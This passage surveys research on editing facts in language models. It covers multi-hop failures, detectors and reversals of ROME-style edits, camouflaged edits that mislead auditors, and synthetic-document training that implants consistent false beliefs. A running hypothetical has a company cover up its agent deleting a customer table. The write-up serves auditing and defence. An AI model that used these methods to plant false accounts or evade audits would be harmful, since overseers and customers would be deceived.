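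| Model | Recalls every single fact | Multi-hop question | Multi-hop question, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| After ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| After MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The edited models could usually recall each fact in the chain but could rarely combine them to answer a multi-hop question. Writing out the steps helped models edited with ROME considerably, probably because each step then required recalling only one fact. The gap between recalling facts and combining them was even wider for edits that reflected real changes, such as a new head of government. On these edits, ROME and MEMIT both reduced multi-hop accuracy from 34.3% to 0.3% without written reasoning. With it, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 38.2% for MEND and to 11.3% for ROME.

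Zhong and colleagues concluded that these methods hard-code an answer instead of integrating a fact. Their alternative, MeLLo, keeps the edits as text outside the model. It splits each question into steps, looks up the most relevant edit at each step and asks the model whether that edit contradicts the tentative answer. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo answered 52.1% of the questions about invented edits when it stored the edits for one case, and 30.9% when it stored the edits for 3,000 cases.

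Later results on the same questions depend on how answers are scored. ROME's earlier score on GPT-J was 7.4%, but it averaged 26.3% in *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025), where the best method reached 36.5%. In the same tests, ROME's score on GPT-2 XL fell from 38.5% on two-hop questions to 16.7% on four-hop ones. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports that four methods with external stores, including MeLLo, struggled to reach 20% on three of four versions of the test when scored per case. Zhong and colleagues also corrected part of their dataset in September 2024 because some of its edits conflicted with each other. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, but none of these results suggests that an edit reliably reaches facts several steps away.

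### Why some facts move together and others do not

A possible explanation is that an edit spreads along similarities in how the model stores facts, and that these similarities often don't match the logical connections. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this using gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list with one number for each weight, showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability. For two facts x and y, they compute

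GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

Here q is the question about a fact, a is its answer, ∇P is the gradient, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient for fact x is (3, 4). Somebody raises the probability of x's answer by changing the weights a small distance in that direction. A second fact with gradient (4, 3) has a cosine similarity to x of 24/25 = 0.96, so the probability of its answer goes up too. A third fact with gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, so the probability of its answer hardly changes. The calculation doesn't depend on what the facts mean, so the edit could change the answer to a fact unrelated to x and miss one that follows directly from it.

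Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and compared the similarity scores with performance on RippleEdits. The correlation reached 0.85 for facts that should change, but they found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same.

Gradient similarity also helps to explain some odd mistakes. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit strengthened both. When asked which language he speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria", which had a much higher similarity to the edited fact than "Arabic" did. When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and questioned it in the other, the similarities were close to zero and the edits mostly failed to carry over. In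 their summary, the researchers attribute all three problems to low similarity, but the similarity they measured for negation was high.

In the deleted-table case, a weight edit could therefore make the agent more likely to write "the disk did not fail" as well as "the disk failed", without changing its expectations about replacement orders. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this is still only a correlation. ROME and MEMIT also don't change the weights by simply following a gradient, so the two-weight example motivates the measure but doesn't prove that it works.

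The same similarities could explain why edits damage facts that should not change. Some researchers call this damage the "ripple effect", a term others use for the changes that should happen. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that even the best editing method they tested severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that the side effects of unlearning are largest for topics close in meaning to the target and fade for more distant ones.

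Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict such side effects before making an edit. They compared gradient similarity with a simpler measure, the similarity between two facts' activations at a single layer. Across three models and five editing methods, the correlation with the size of the change in the second fact was 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity and 0.70 to 0.92 for activation similarity. The researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations. They also measured how much an answer shifted, not whether it shifted to the correct new one. A high score can help identify facts that an edit may have disturbed, but it doesn't show that those facts were updated correctly.

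### Newer methods and models that reason first

More recent methods try to update the dependent facts too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 839 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects. The paper's own method, JNO, chooses the new values for an edited fact and its dependents together. It limits changes that might leak into facts that should stay the same, and rejects an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers. The table gives percentages for four of the methods on Llama 3 8B. "Reasoning" covers questions that use the new fact as a step towards the answer, and the last column covers other facts about the same subject that should not change.

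| Method | New answer | Logical consequences | Reasoning | Other names | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

The researchers generated a set of dependent facts for each edit and used every method to edit those facts too. Developers who wrote out the consequences of the disk story and edited them all might therefore still get an inconsistent agent. These scores count every edit request, including those that failed, so they are not directly comparable with the averages from 2023.

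Trying to spread an edit to dependent facts can corrupt other facts. Huang and colleagues found that, on average, five existing methods applied to GPT-J updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. For example, an agent might learn that the disk failed but lose track of who owned the table.

Tests that let the model write a full answer give lower scores. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used another model to judge whether each answer had the right meaning. After AlphaEdit made all the edits in their zsRE test, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer 69.5% of the time but correctly answered only 8.6% of questions about dependent facts.

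They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The table shows the model's percentages after single edits. SCR keeps the new facts in a text store and puts the relevant ones in the prompt.

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Dependent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 |

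Here the weight edits often failed even on the fact they were meant to change. In individual cases, Ren and colleagues found that an edit could produce the right next word, but the model often returned to the old knowledge in the reasoning that followed. In other cases it made up a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning coherent, or stopped addressing the question.

*CRANE* (2026) reports failures in models that process both images and text and reason before answering. According to the paper, these failures had gone unnoticed because the standard tests don't cover the reasoning. An agent that reasons for several lines about a date filter and then blames the disk could pass a test that covers only its final answer.

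The table's deletion is also a harder case than most of these examples because it is an event, with a time, a command, an agent and a customer. When Ren and colleagues edited events of this kind, most weight-editing methods did poorly with even a single edit. Retrieval again did best in almost every setting. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues tested models with more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems that companies use as agents.

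### Whether a contradiction reveals an edit

An agent contradicts itself if it blames a disk failure and then describes every disk as healthy. In these experiments, the researchers knew which fact they had changed and had a list of questions that depended on it, so the results don't establish that an auditor could find hidden edits by looking for such contradictions. An auditor without that knowledge would have to check every fact that somebody might have edited. At 25 questions per fact, checking 100,000 facts would take 2.5 million questions.

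Many of the contradictions would also be unrelated to editing. RippleEdits cannot show how common these are, because it filters out questions that the unedited model got wrong. Zhong and colleagues did test the unedited model, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how strong a contradiction is as evidence of editing.

Before any edit, GPT-J recalled every fact in each chain but missed the multi-hop question that combined them in 59.5% of cases. After ROME edits, it recalled all the facts in 84.6% of cases and answered the multi-hop question correctly in 7.4%. The overlap between those two groups is unknown, so it recalled all the facts but missed the question in between 77.2% and 84.6% of cases. This inconsistency was therefore only 1.3 to 1.4 times as common after an edit as before. An auditor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a chain had been edited would raise that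 estimate to between 56% and 59% after finding the inconsistency.

GPT-J is an old model, and a contradiction should be stronger evidence of a hidden edit in a model that rarely makes ordinary mistakes. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger models revise probabilities more consistently when they see new evidence. But large models can still update poorly. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B estimate opponents' poker hands, and its estimates stayed closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the opponents' actions implied.

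*AGM-Bench* tested seven unedited models on 2,400 invented scenarios in which new information arrives. The models usually accepted the information and stayed consistent, but they also changed beliefs that the information did not affect. After several revisions, they often kept information that a later statement had withdrawn. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. An auditor could mistake an unedited agent that keeps a withdrawn explanation for an edited agent that has returned to the one it held before the edit.

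Even checking a model against the rules of probability is a poor way to detect an edit. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. In the artificial world built by Hase and colleagues, the model's error on this rule was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. A sentence and the claim that the sentence is true should also have the same probability. The model's error on this second rule rose from 0.40 to 0.52, but it was already large before editing.

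Several contradictions that point to the same earlier story would be better evidence of an edit than a single one, because ordinary mistakes, unlike traces of an overwritten fact, have no obvious reason to agree with each other. If the agent's answers about the support ticket, the repair to the filter code and the missing disk alert all implied that it had deleted the table itself, an investigator would have good reason to suspect an edit. But old answers made up only about a fifth of the failures that Cohen and colleagues labelled for ROME on LLaMA. At that rate, two out of ten wrong answers might point back to the deletion.

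The agent may not notice inconsistencies that an auditor could find, and none of these experiments asked an edited model whether anything seemed wrong. RippleEdits asks each question separately, so the model never sees two conflicting answers together. Reasoning before answering could bring them together, but the made-up explanations that Ren and colleagues found suggest that the model might explain the conflict away. For example, if asked why the other tables on disk 4 survived, the agent could reply that the lost table had been on a different disk.

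## Finding and undoing rewritten facts

ROME and similar editing methods leave marks in a model's probabilities, activations and weights. Software can search for these marks, so an auditor looking for hidden edits does not have to rely on contradictions in the model's answers. What the auditor can find depends on what they start with. Some detection methods need a list of suspect facts and others need only the edited weights, but the simplest needs a copy of the weights from before the edit.

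### With a list of suspect facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* trains a classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which works similarly to MEND. They kept only the edits that still worked when they reworded the prompt. For each fact, they recorded the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple decision rules, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

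They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that really were edits) with recall (the share of edits that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 as a percentage. The first row is a control, with the classifier trained on the same facts in an unedited model.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
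|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

ROME edits are the easiest to find because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, so the edited ones stand out less. The classifier therefore detects edits that strongly affect the model's confidence, whether or not the new fact is true, and could miss an edit with a smaller effect.

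Even the best result in the table is only good enough for a short list of suspects. For ROME edits in GPT-J on zsRE, precision was 98.6% and recall was 97.4%. Assuming that half of the test facts were edits, as in the training set, the false positive rate was

0.974 × (1 − 0.986) / 0.986 ≈ 1.4%

If developers had edited 1 fact in 1,000, only about 7% of the classifier's alarms would be correct. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 20% for MEMIT edits on CounterFact.

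An auditor also needs examples of edited facts to train the classifier, and a developer who is hiding edits won't supply them. The researchers propose making practice edits in a related model instead. They trained classifiers on edits to the original GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then tested them on versions that other people had further trained to follow instructions. Accuracy fell only slightly. For ROME edits on zsRE, F1 was 95% on the instruction-tuned GPT-2 XL, compared with 96.6% on the original.

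The classifiers usually still worked when the facts came from a different dataset, with F1 scores between 83% and 91% for ROME and between 70% and 77% for MEMIT. But classifiers trained on MALMEN's zsRE edits scored 25.9% on CounterFact with GPT-J and 6.8% with GPT-2 XL, far worse than guessing. All these tests assume that the auditor knows which editing method the developers used. The researchers did not test classifiers on edits made with a different method from the one they were trained on, or on facts that developers had changed through ordinary fine-tuning.

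Later detectors try to identify the type of edit or need less preparation. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts edits into five malicious types and one benign type. Its eight detectors for open and closed models performed reasonably well, but the researchers say the detectors are still some way from identifying the types accurately. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that needs only the edited model and a suspect prompt. It reached an F1 score of 84.2%, and its top five guesses included the original answer 74.5% of the time.

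Someone investigating the deleted table would have very few facts to check, since the cause of the loss is the obvious candidate for rewriting. Making suitable practice edits would be harder. The facts in these datasets are mostly encyclopedic, such as a person's native language or a building's location, and a classifier trained on them might not recognise an edit to the history of one company's server.

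### With only the edited weights

Youssef and colleagues wanted to find edits without a list of facts that might have been changed. Their method, EditScope, uses the edited matrix to identify the object that the edit inserted. The input text is always the same five meaningless tokens, and the matrix varies instead.

To train it, the researchers made hundreds of separate edits to a model and saved the edited matrix from each one along with the object it inserted. They then put these matrices into the model one at a time, each time adjusting the other weights in a single layer so that the model would respond to the five tokens with the object that edit had inserted. After training on 600 matrices, they tested whether the model named the right object when they put in matrices from new edits. The table shows the percentage of ROME edits for which it did. The "new relations" did not appear in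 the training set.

| Model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

The lowest scores for r-ROME, an improved version of ROME, were 88.5% on familiar relations and 85.5% on new ones, both with Qwen2.5.

EditScope recovers only the object of an edited fact. If it returns "Glasgow", the auditor knows that somebody inserted Glasgow but not what the edit says about it. The researchers trained a separate classifier to identify the relation from the edited matrix. There were 30 possible relations, so guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The classifier was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3. Neither tool identifies the subject. In the deleted-table case, EditScope might return "disk failure", but the investigator would still have to work out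 which loss the failure was supposed to explain.

EditScope's accuracy also depends on the editing method. It identified more than 99% of the objects that MEND inserted. For MEMIT, it identified 91% in Qwen2.5 but 66% in Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit, it identified only 2% to 3%. The researchers attribute this to AlphaEdit making the new object less dominant in the weights.

EditScope doesn't use the original matrix when it reads a new edit, but all of its training matrices came from edits to the original model. An auditor who has that model can find the edit more easily by subtracting one matrix from the other. An auditor who doesn't have it would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect model, so every training matrix would also contain the hidden edit. It is unclear how well EditScope would work in that case.

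### Taking the edited matrix apart

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to remove an edit that needs no practice edits and no information about the edited fact. It relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and produces an output in one direction, u. The strength of the response is a number σ, called a singular value. The decomposition lists the pieces from strongest to weakest. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

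A ROME edit adds a column multiplied by a row to the matrix, and this product has the same form as one of these pieces. Suppose the original matrix has three pieces, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the edit adds a fourth with strength 10 at right angles to the others. The edited matrix then has pieces with strengths 10, 3, 2 and 1. Deleting the strongest piece restores the original matrix exactly, and the person deleting it doesn't need to know which fact the edit changed.

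If the edit had a strength of 2.5, the order would be 3, 2.5, 2 and 1. Deleting the strongest piece would remove something the model had learned and leave the edit in place. Deleting the top two would remove the edit, but also that learned piece. In a real matrix, the edit also overlaps with existing pieces, so the decomposition can spread the edit over several of them.

GPT-2 XL is close to the simple case. The similarity between the ROME update and the strongest piece of the edited matrix was 0.98, where 1 means they have the same direction. In Llama 3 it was only 0.20, and the second, third and fourth pieces were more similar to the update. The researchers tried deleting the strongest 1 to 15 pieces for 310 ROME edits. The table shows how often the model's next token then matched the original model's, and how often the model still gave the edited answer after the best number of deletions.

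| Model | Match after deleting 1 piece (%) | Best match (%) | Pieces deleted for best match | Edited answer remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

The deletions seem to do little other harm. Removing 15 pieces from the edited Llama 3 barely changed its scores on six standard language tasks.

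The match rates probably overstate how many facts the repair restored, because they compare only the next token. Given the prompt "Tim Tebow plays", the original Llama 3 produced "for the New York Mets" and the repaired model produced "for the New York Jets". Both begin with "for", so this counts as a match. In many other examples, the original model's output didn't include the fact either. For "Core 2 was created by", both models produced "the same team that brought".

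The researchers also chose the number of deletions by checking results against the original model's answers, which an auditor without that model could not do. For ROME, the exact number matters little beyond about ten. For AlphaEdit, the best results took 475 deletions in GPT-2 XL, which restored 81% of the original answers, and 2,162 in Llama 3, which restored 64%. Those 2,162 deletions removed more than half of the pieces in each edited matrix. MEMIT edits were also harder to undo than ROME edits in Qwen2.5, where the best result was 55%.

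The same operation can hint at whether anyone edited a matrix. The researchers took 100 passages from Wikipedia and had 16 versions of each model continue them, with between 0 and 15 of the strongest pieces missing. Edited models produced more distinct continuations. GPT-J averaged 2.46 per passage after an edit and 1.37 without one, while Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. An auditor could run this test without suspecting any particular fact, but the researchers compare averages and don't give a false positive rate, so it isn't clear how much the test could show about a single model.

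In the older GPT models, the edit also makes the rows of the matrix much more alike. In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold for one relation, which would make the edited layer easy to find. Llama 3 showed no significant increase.

### Undoing one edit among many

Deleting the strongest pieces removes useful edits along with harmful ones. The company in the deleted-table case might also have edited its agent's weights to update a supplier's name. An investigator would want to keep that edit while undoing the disk story.

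*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for undoing only chosen edits. The method keeps the strongest pieces but learns which individual numbers within them to shrink. It doesn't need the original model, because it uses a version of the edited model with the strongest pieces deleted as a guide to the original answers. However, it needs a list of facts already identified as edits.

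In one test, researchers made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL using CounterFact and tried to reverse 50 of them. For the reversed facts, the model's next token matched the original model's 96% of the time. For the other 50, it still matched the edited model's 74% of the time, compared with 21% when they deleted the strongest pieces entirely. Results were worse with MEMIT on Llama 3, at 59% for the reversed facts and 55% for the rest.

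A second edit may work just as well. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change the chosen facts back. For MEMIT on Llama 3, this restored the same 59% and preserved 77% of the other edits. Their own method usually preserved more of the other edits on zsRE, and re-editing preserved more on CounterFact.

### Recovering the old answer with a prompt

*One Mask to Rule Them All* reverses many different edits by switching off the same small set of weights. The researchers trained a mask, which sets selected weights in one edited layer to zero, on ROME and MEMIT edits to ten kinds of fact, then tested it on edits not used in training. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights made the models favour the original answer over the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases. Applying the mask during editing instead cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%. So these edits seem to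 depend on a common mechanism as well as on changes specific to each fact.

If the old answer is still available inside the model, an auditor might recover it without changing the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called MEMENTO, which places a prefix of 16 extra vectors in front of a question. The vectors are in the form the model uses for its input tokens, but they don't have to correspond to actual words.

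The researchers edited 1,000 facts and trained the prefix to make the edited model more likely to give the original answers and less likely to give the new ones. Two further terms in the training objective kept the prefix from disturbing unrelated text and pulled the edited model's predictions towards those of the original model. They then tested the same 16-vector prefix on 1,000 other edited facts that were not used in training, so the prefix could not simply have stored their answers.

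Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80.07% of the new facts. In the same tests, One Mask averaged about 73%. The researchers also searched for a prefix made of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a chat window. It recovered 49.0% on average, ranging from 43% to 56%.

The prefix seems to work partly by stopping the edit from taking effect. It comes before the subject, so it can change the subject's key and reduce its overlap with the edited key. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64% to 87%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reduction was similar for the facts that MEMENTO failed to recover.

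Using the prefix requires only a prompt, but training it requires 1,000 known edits, their original answers and the original model's predictions. Even searching for a text prefix requires access to the model's gradients. An auditor might prepare a prefix on a related model, as with the classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, but the tests applied each prefix to the same base model it was developed on. The prefixes did transfer between editing methods, with an average recovery of about 79% on methods they had not been trained on. However, all five methods calculated their keys and values in the same way as MEMIT, which makes this result less impressive.

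MEMENTO is also not a detector, because its prefixes change the answers of unedited models too. When Baser, Yeo and colleagues applied the prefixes to such models, the share of factual questions answered correctly rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. The prefixes therefore turned wrong answers into right ones for at least 19% of the questions, and an auditor who treated every changed answer as a sign of editing would have a false positive rate at least that high.

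A recovered answer suggests that the edit suppressed the old fact without erasing it. Lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain the recovery of 80% of the facts, though they could explain some, since a model may be able to infer a person's native language from their name. The researchers add that recovering the old answer does not show that the knowledge is intact in any particular place in the model.

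Recovering an earlier answer with a prefix also does not show that the model knows about the edit. With the prefix, the agent may say that it misread a date filter, while without it, the agent still blames the disk. The agent has gone back to its earlier answer, but it may have no information that this answer came first or that somebody replaced it. The auditor has two conflicting answers and needs other evidence, such as the database's log, to decide which is true.

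There may also be no old answer to recover. If the developers never trained the agent on the job's transcripts or on text about it, removing the disk edit would leave an agent that doesn't know what happened to the table. In the experiments, the models had usually learned the original facts from large amounts of text before being edited.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

An auditor who has a copy of the original weights avoids many of these difficulties. They can ask both models the same questions and see which answers differ, or subtract one set of weights from the other. A single ROME edit changes only one matrix, so the nonzero differences will all be in that matrix and identify the edited layer.

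The difference also indicates which subject the developers edited. In the two-dimensional example of a ROME edit, subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both lie along (1, 0), which is the key of the deleted table. The auditor can calculate the keys of other possible subjects and check how well each one lines up with the rows. The disks' key doesn't line up at all, and the similarly named table's key lines up only partly.

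Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for real models in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. In ROME's formula, the matrix C distorts the direction of the key, so they multiplied the difference by C to undo the distortion. For MEMIT, they could estimate C well enough from only 100 text samples. When developers make several edits in one batch, the difference generally has as many independent pieces as there are edits.

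They tested the method on batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit in three models. Given a list of candidates that included the true subjects, it found 93% to 100% of them on average. It worked as well on AlphaEdit, where EditScope had failed, as on MEMIT. Comparing only the two models' outputs was less reliable for large batches. With 100 edits, this comparison found 43% to 96% of the subjects, depending on the model, the dataset and the editing method.

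To find what the developers had changed about each subject, Sun and colleagues looked for the question that the edited model answered with much more certainty than the original model. For MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the right question ranked first 35% to 57% of the time and in the top 20 at least 94% of the time. The auditor can then ask the original model the same question. With 100 edits, the whole procedure placed the original answer among its first 20 suggestions for 74% to 81% of CounterFact edits and 42% to 65% of zsRE edits.

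Developers can make this harder. Sun and colleagues designed a camouflaged edit that affects the edited subjects in the same way, but makes the difference point partly towards unrelated subjects. It moved the true subjects from an average position of 51 in the list of candidates to 394, while 96% of the edits still worked. They also proved that an auditor can't detect the camouflage from the structure of the difference alone. But the matrix has still changed, and the auditor can still ask both models the same questions.

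A digest is enough if the auditor only needs to know whether the weights changed. As with digests of stored conversations, someone other than the developers must have recorded it before the edit. The auditor must also be sure that the company is running the weights it submits for checking. Every legitimate update changes the digest too, so a company that updates its model each month would need to keep the old versions so an auditor could find out what each update did.

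For open models, a trusted copy often exists because the original developer has published the weights. For an agent a company trained privately, there may be no copy outside the company's control. An auditor would then have to use the other methods. Researchers have measured their success rates mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and on editing methods they chose themselves.

Almost all of these tests also concern small, direct changes to the weights. If the developers had trained the agent on hundreds of false incident reports about the disk, a digest would still show that the model had changed. But the difference between the old and new weights would mix the effects of every document and lack the simple structure that lets an auditor identify the edited subject.

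## Training a model on a consistent false account

A direct weight edit changes a fact but usually doesn't change the model's answers about what follows from it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the developers write those consequences into the training documents.

### From a story to a training set

*Believe It or Not* gives a full procedure, adapted from one that Anthropic researchers published earlier in 2025. The procedure starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.

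For the deleted table, the account might state that disk 4 failed at 02:10 on Tuesday and held only this customer's table, because the company had moved the other tables a week earlier. It might add that nobody got an alert because the hardware monitor was offline for maintenance, and that a technician fitted a spare. Each of these details settles a question that "the disk failed" leaves open, such as why the other tables survived. The researchers give a similar example in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, and a model would need information about whether the year has a different length or something keeps it the same.

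A language model then turns the account into documents. It lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and then criticises and revises each one. For each false fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. This cost roughly $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5 and would have cost about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

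They mixed these with 40,000 pages of ordinary web text and used LoRA to train the model to predict the next token throughout. Each synthetic document began with a short tag, which they did not train the model to predict. Without the tag and the web text, the model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations. With the tag, the model can learn that such documents follow it, which makes the model less likely to produce them elsewhere.

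The researchers also varied the documents to see what made them effective. Stating the claim directly and keeping every document consistent with the account helped a great deal, but making the documents more realistic helped much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference. Models usually began to adopt the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

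When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the model answered direct questions about the fact almost as well as before, but did much worse on questions that depended on it indirectly. Forty thousand paraphrases of one incident report would probably teach the agent to blame the disk when asked. For it to use the disk failure in other work, the developers would also need support tickets, maintenance logs, invoices and meeting notes.

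### Twenty-four false facts

*Believe It or Not* measures "belief depth" by testing whether a model uses the implanted fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as things it learned in ordinary training. "Belief" here is shorthand for these measurements.

In the main experiments, the researchers implanted one false fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They sorted 24 facts into four classes by plausibility.

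| Class | Number | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Event before the model's training cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports in the training data |
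| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

The researchers compared synthetic documents with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for the start of the context and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the account into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit, the method designed to protect existing knowledge.

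AlphaEdit is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was designed for short subject-relation-object triples. A claim such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and a longer sentence that does gives the method a noisier key to edit. Adding many reworded versions of each claim did not reliably help. Still, the claims in a cover story for an accident would be just as hard to express as short triples.

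### Whether the model uses the false fact

Three tests measured how far the false fact spread. In the first, the model carried out a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven after being taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the second, it answered questions about direct consequences of the fact that didn't mention the fact itself, such as questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, it made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several assumptions. One example is a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.

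Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer matched the false account or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used the false fact in all three tests, although less reliably when it was blatantly false. Prompted models did so too. AlphaEdit often inserted only one part of an account, and the edited models mostly failed the tests.

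One of the subtle false facts was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, which a fictional Dr Elena Marconi had supposedly discovered in 2018. The researchers told a model trained on this account that orders clustered at certain percentages, and asked it to improve a trading algorithm. They did not mention Fibonacci, but the model cited Marconi's research and wrote code that used the Fibonacci percentages. Another model, which had learned a false law of gravity, even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

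*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a later experiment that found much less spread. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. These documents concerned broad, contested subjects, so the results may not carry over to a specific event. But they suggest that an agent trained on the disk story could learn that the disk destroyed the table and refer to this in a report on server reliability, yet still check date filters as carefully as it had after its own mistake.

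### Whether the false fact survives a challenge

The researchers next tried to get the models to give up their false facts by telling them "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructing them to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely affected models trained on documents, but it made prompted models abandon many of the false claims.

One model was trained to believe that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when 59% of voters actually rejected it. After the model gave the false result, the researchers told it that another model with false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was wrong with it. The model raised a confused objection to a detail about a six-week ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. When Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions in such claims during four-turn debates, the trained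 models usually defended the claims with details from the false account.

When the researchers named a true fact that conflicted with the false one, the model often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding". Such defences resemble the made-up explanations that Ren and colleagues saw after direct weight edits, but here the developers had supplied the material for them. An agent trained on the disk story would have a ready explanation for why the other tables survived.

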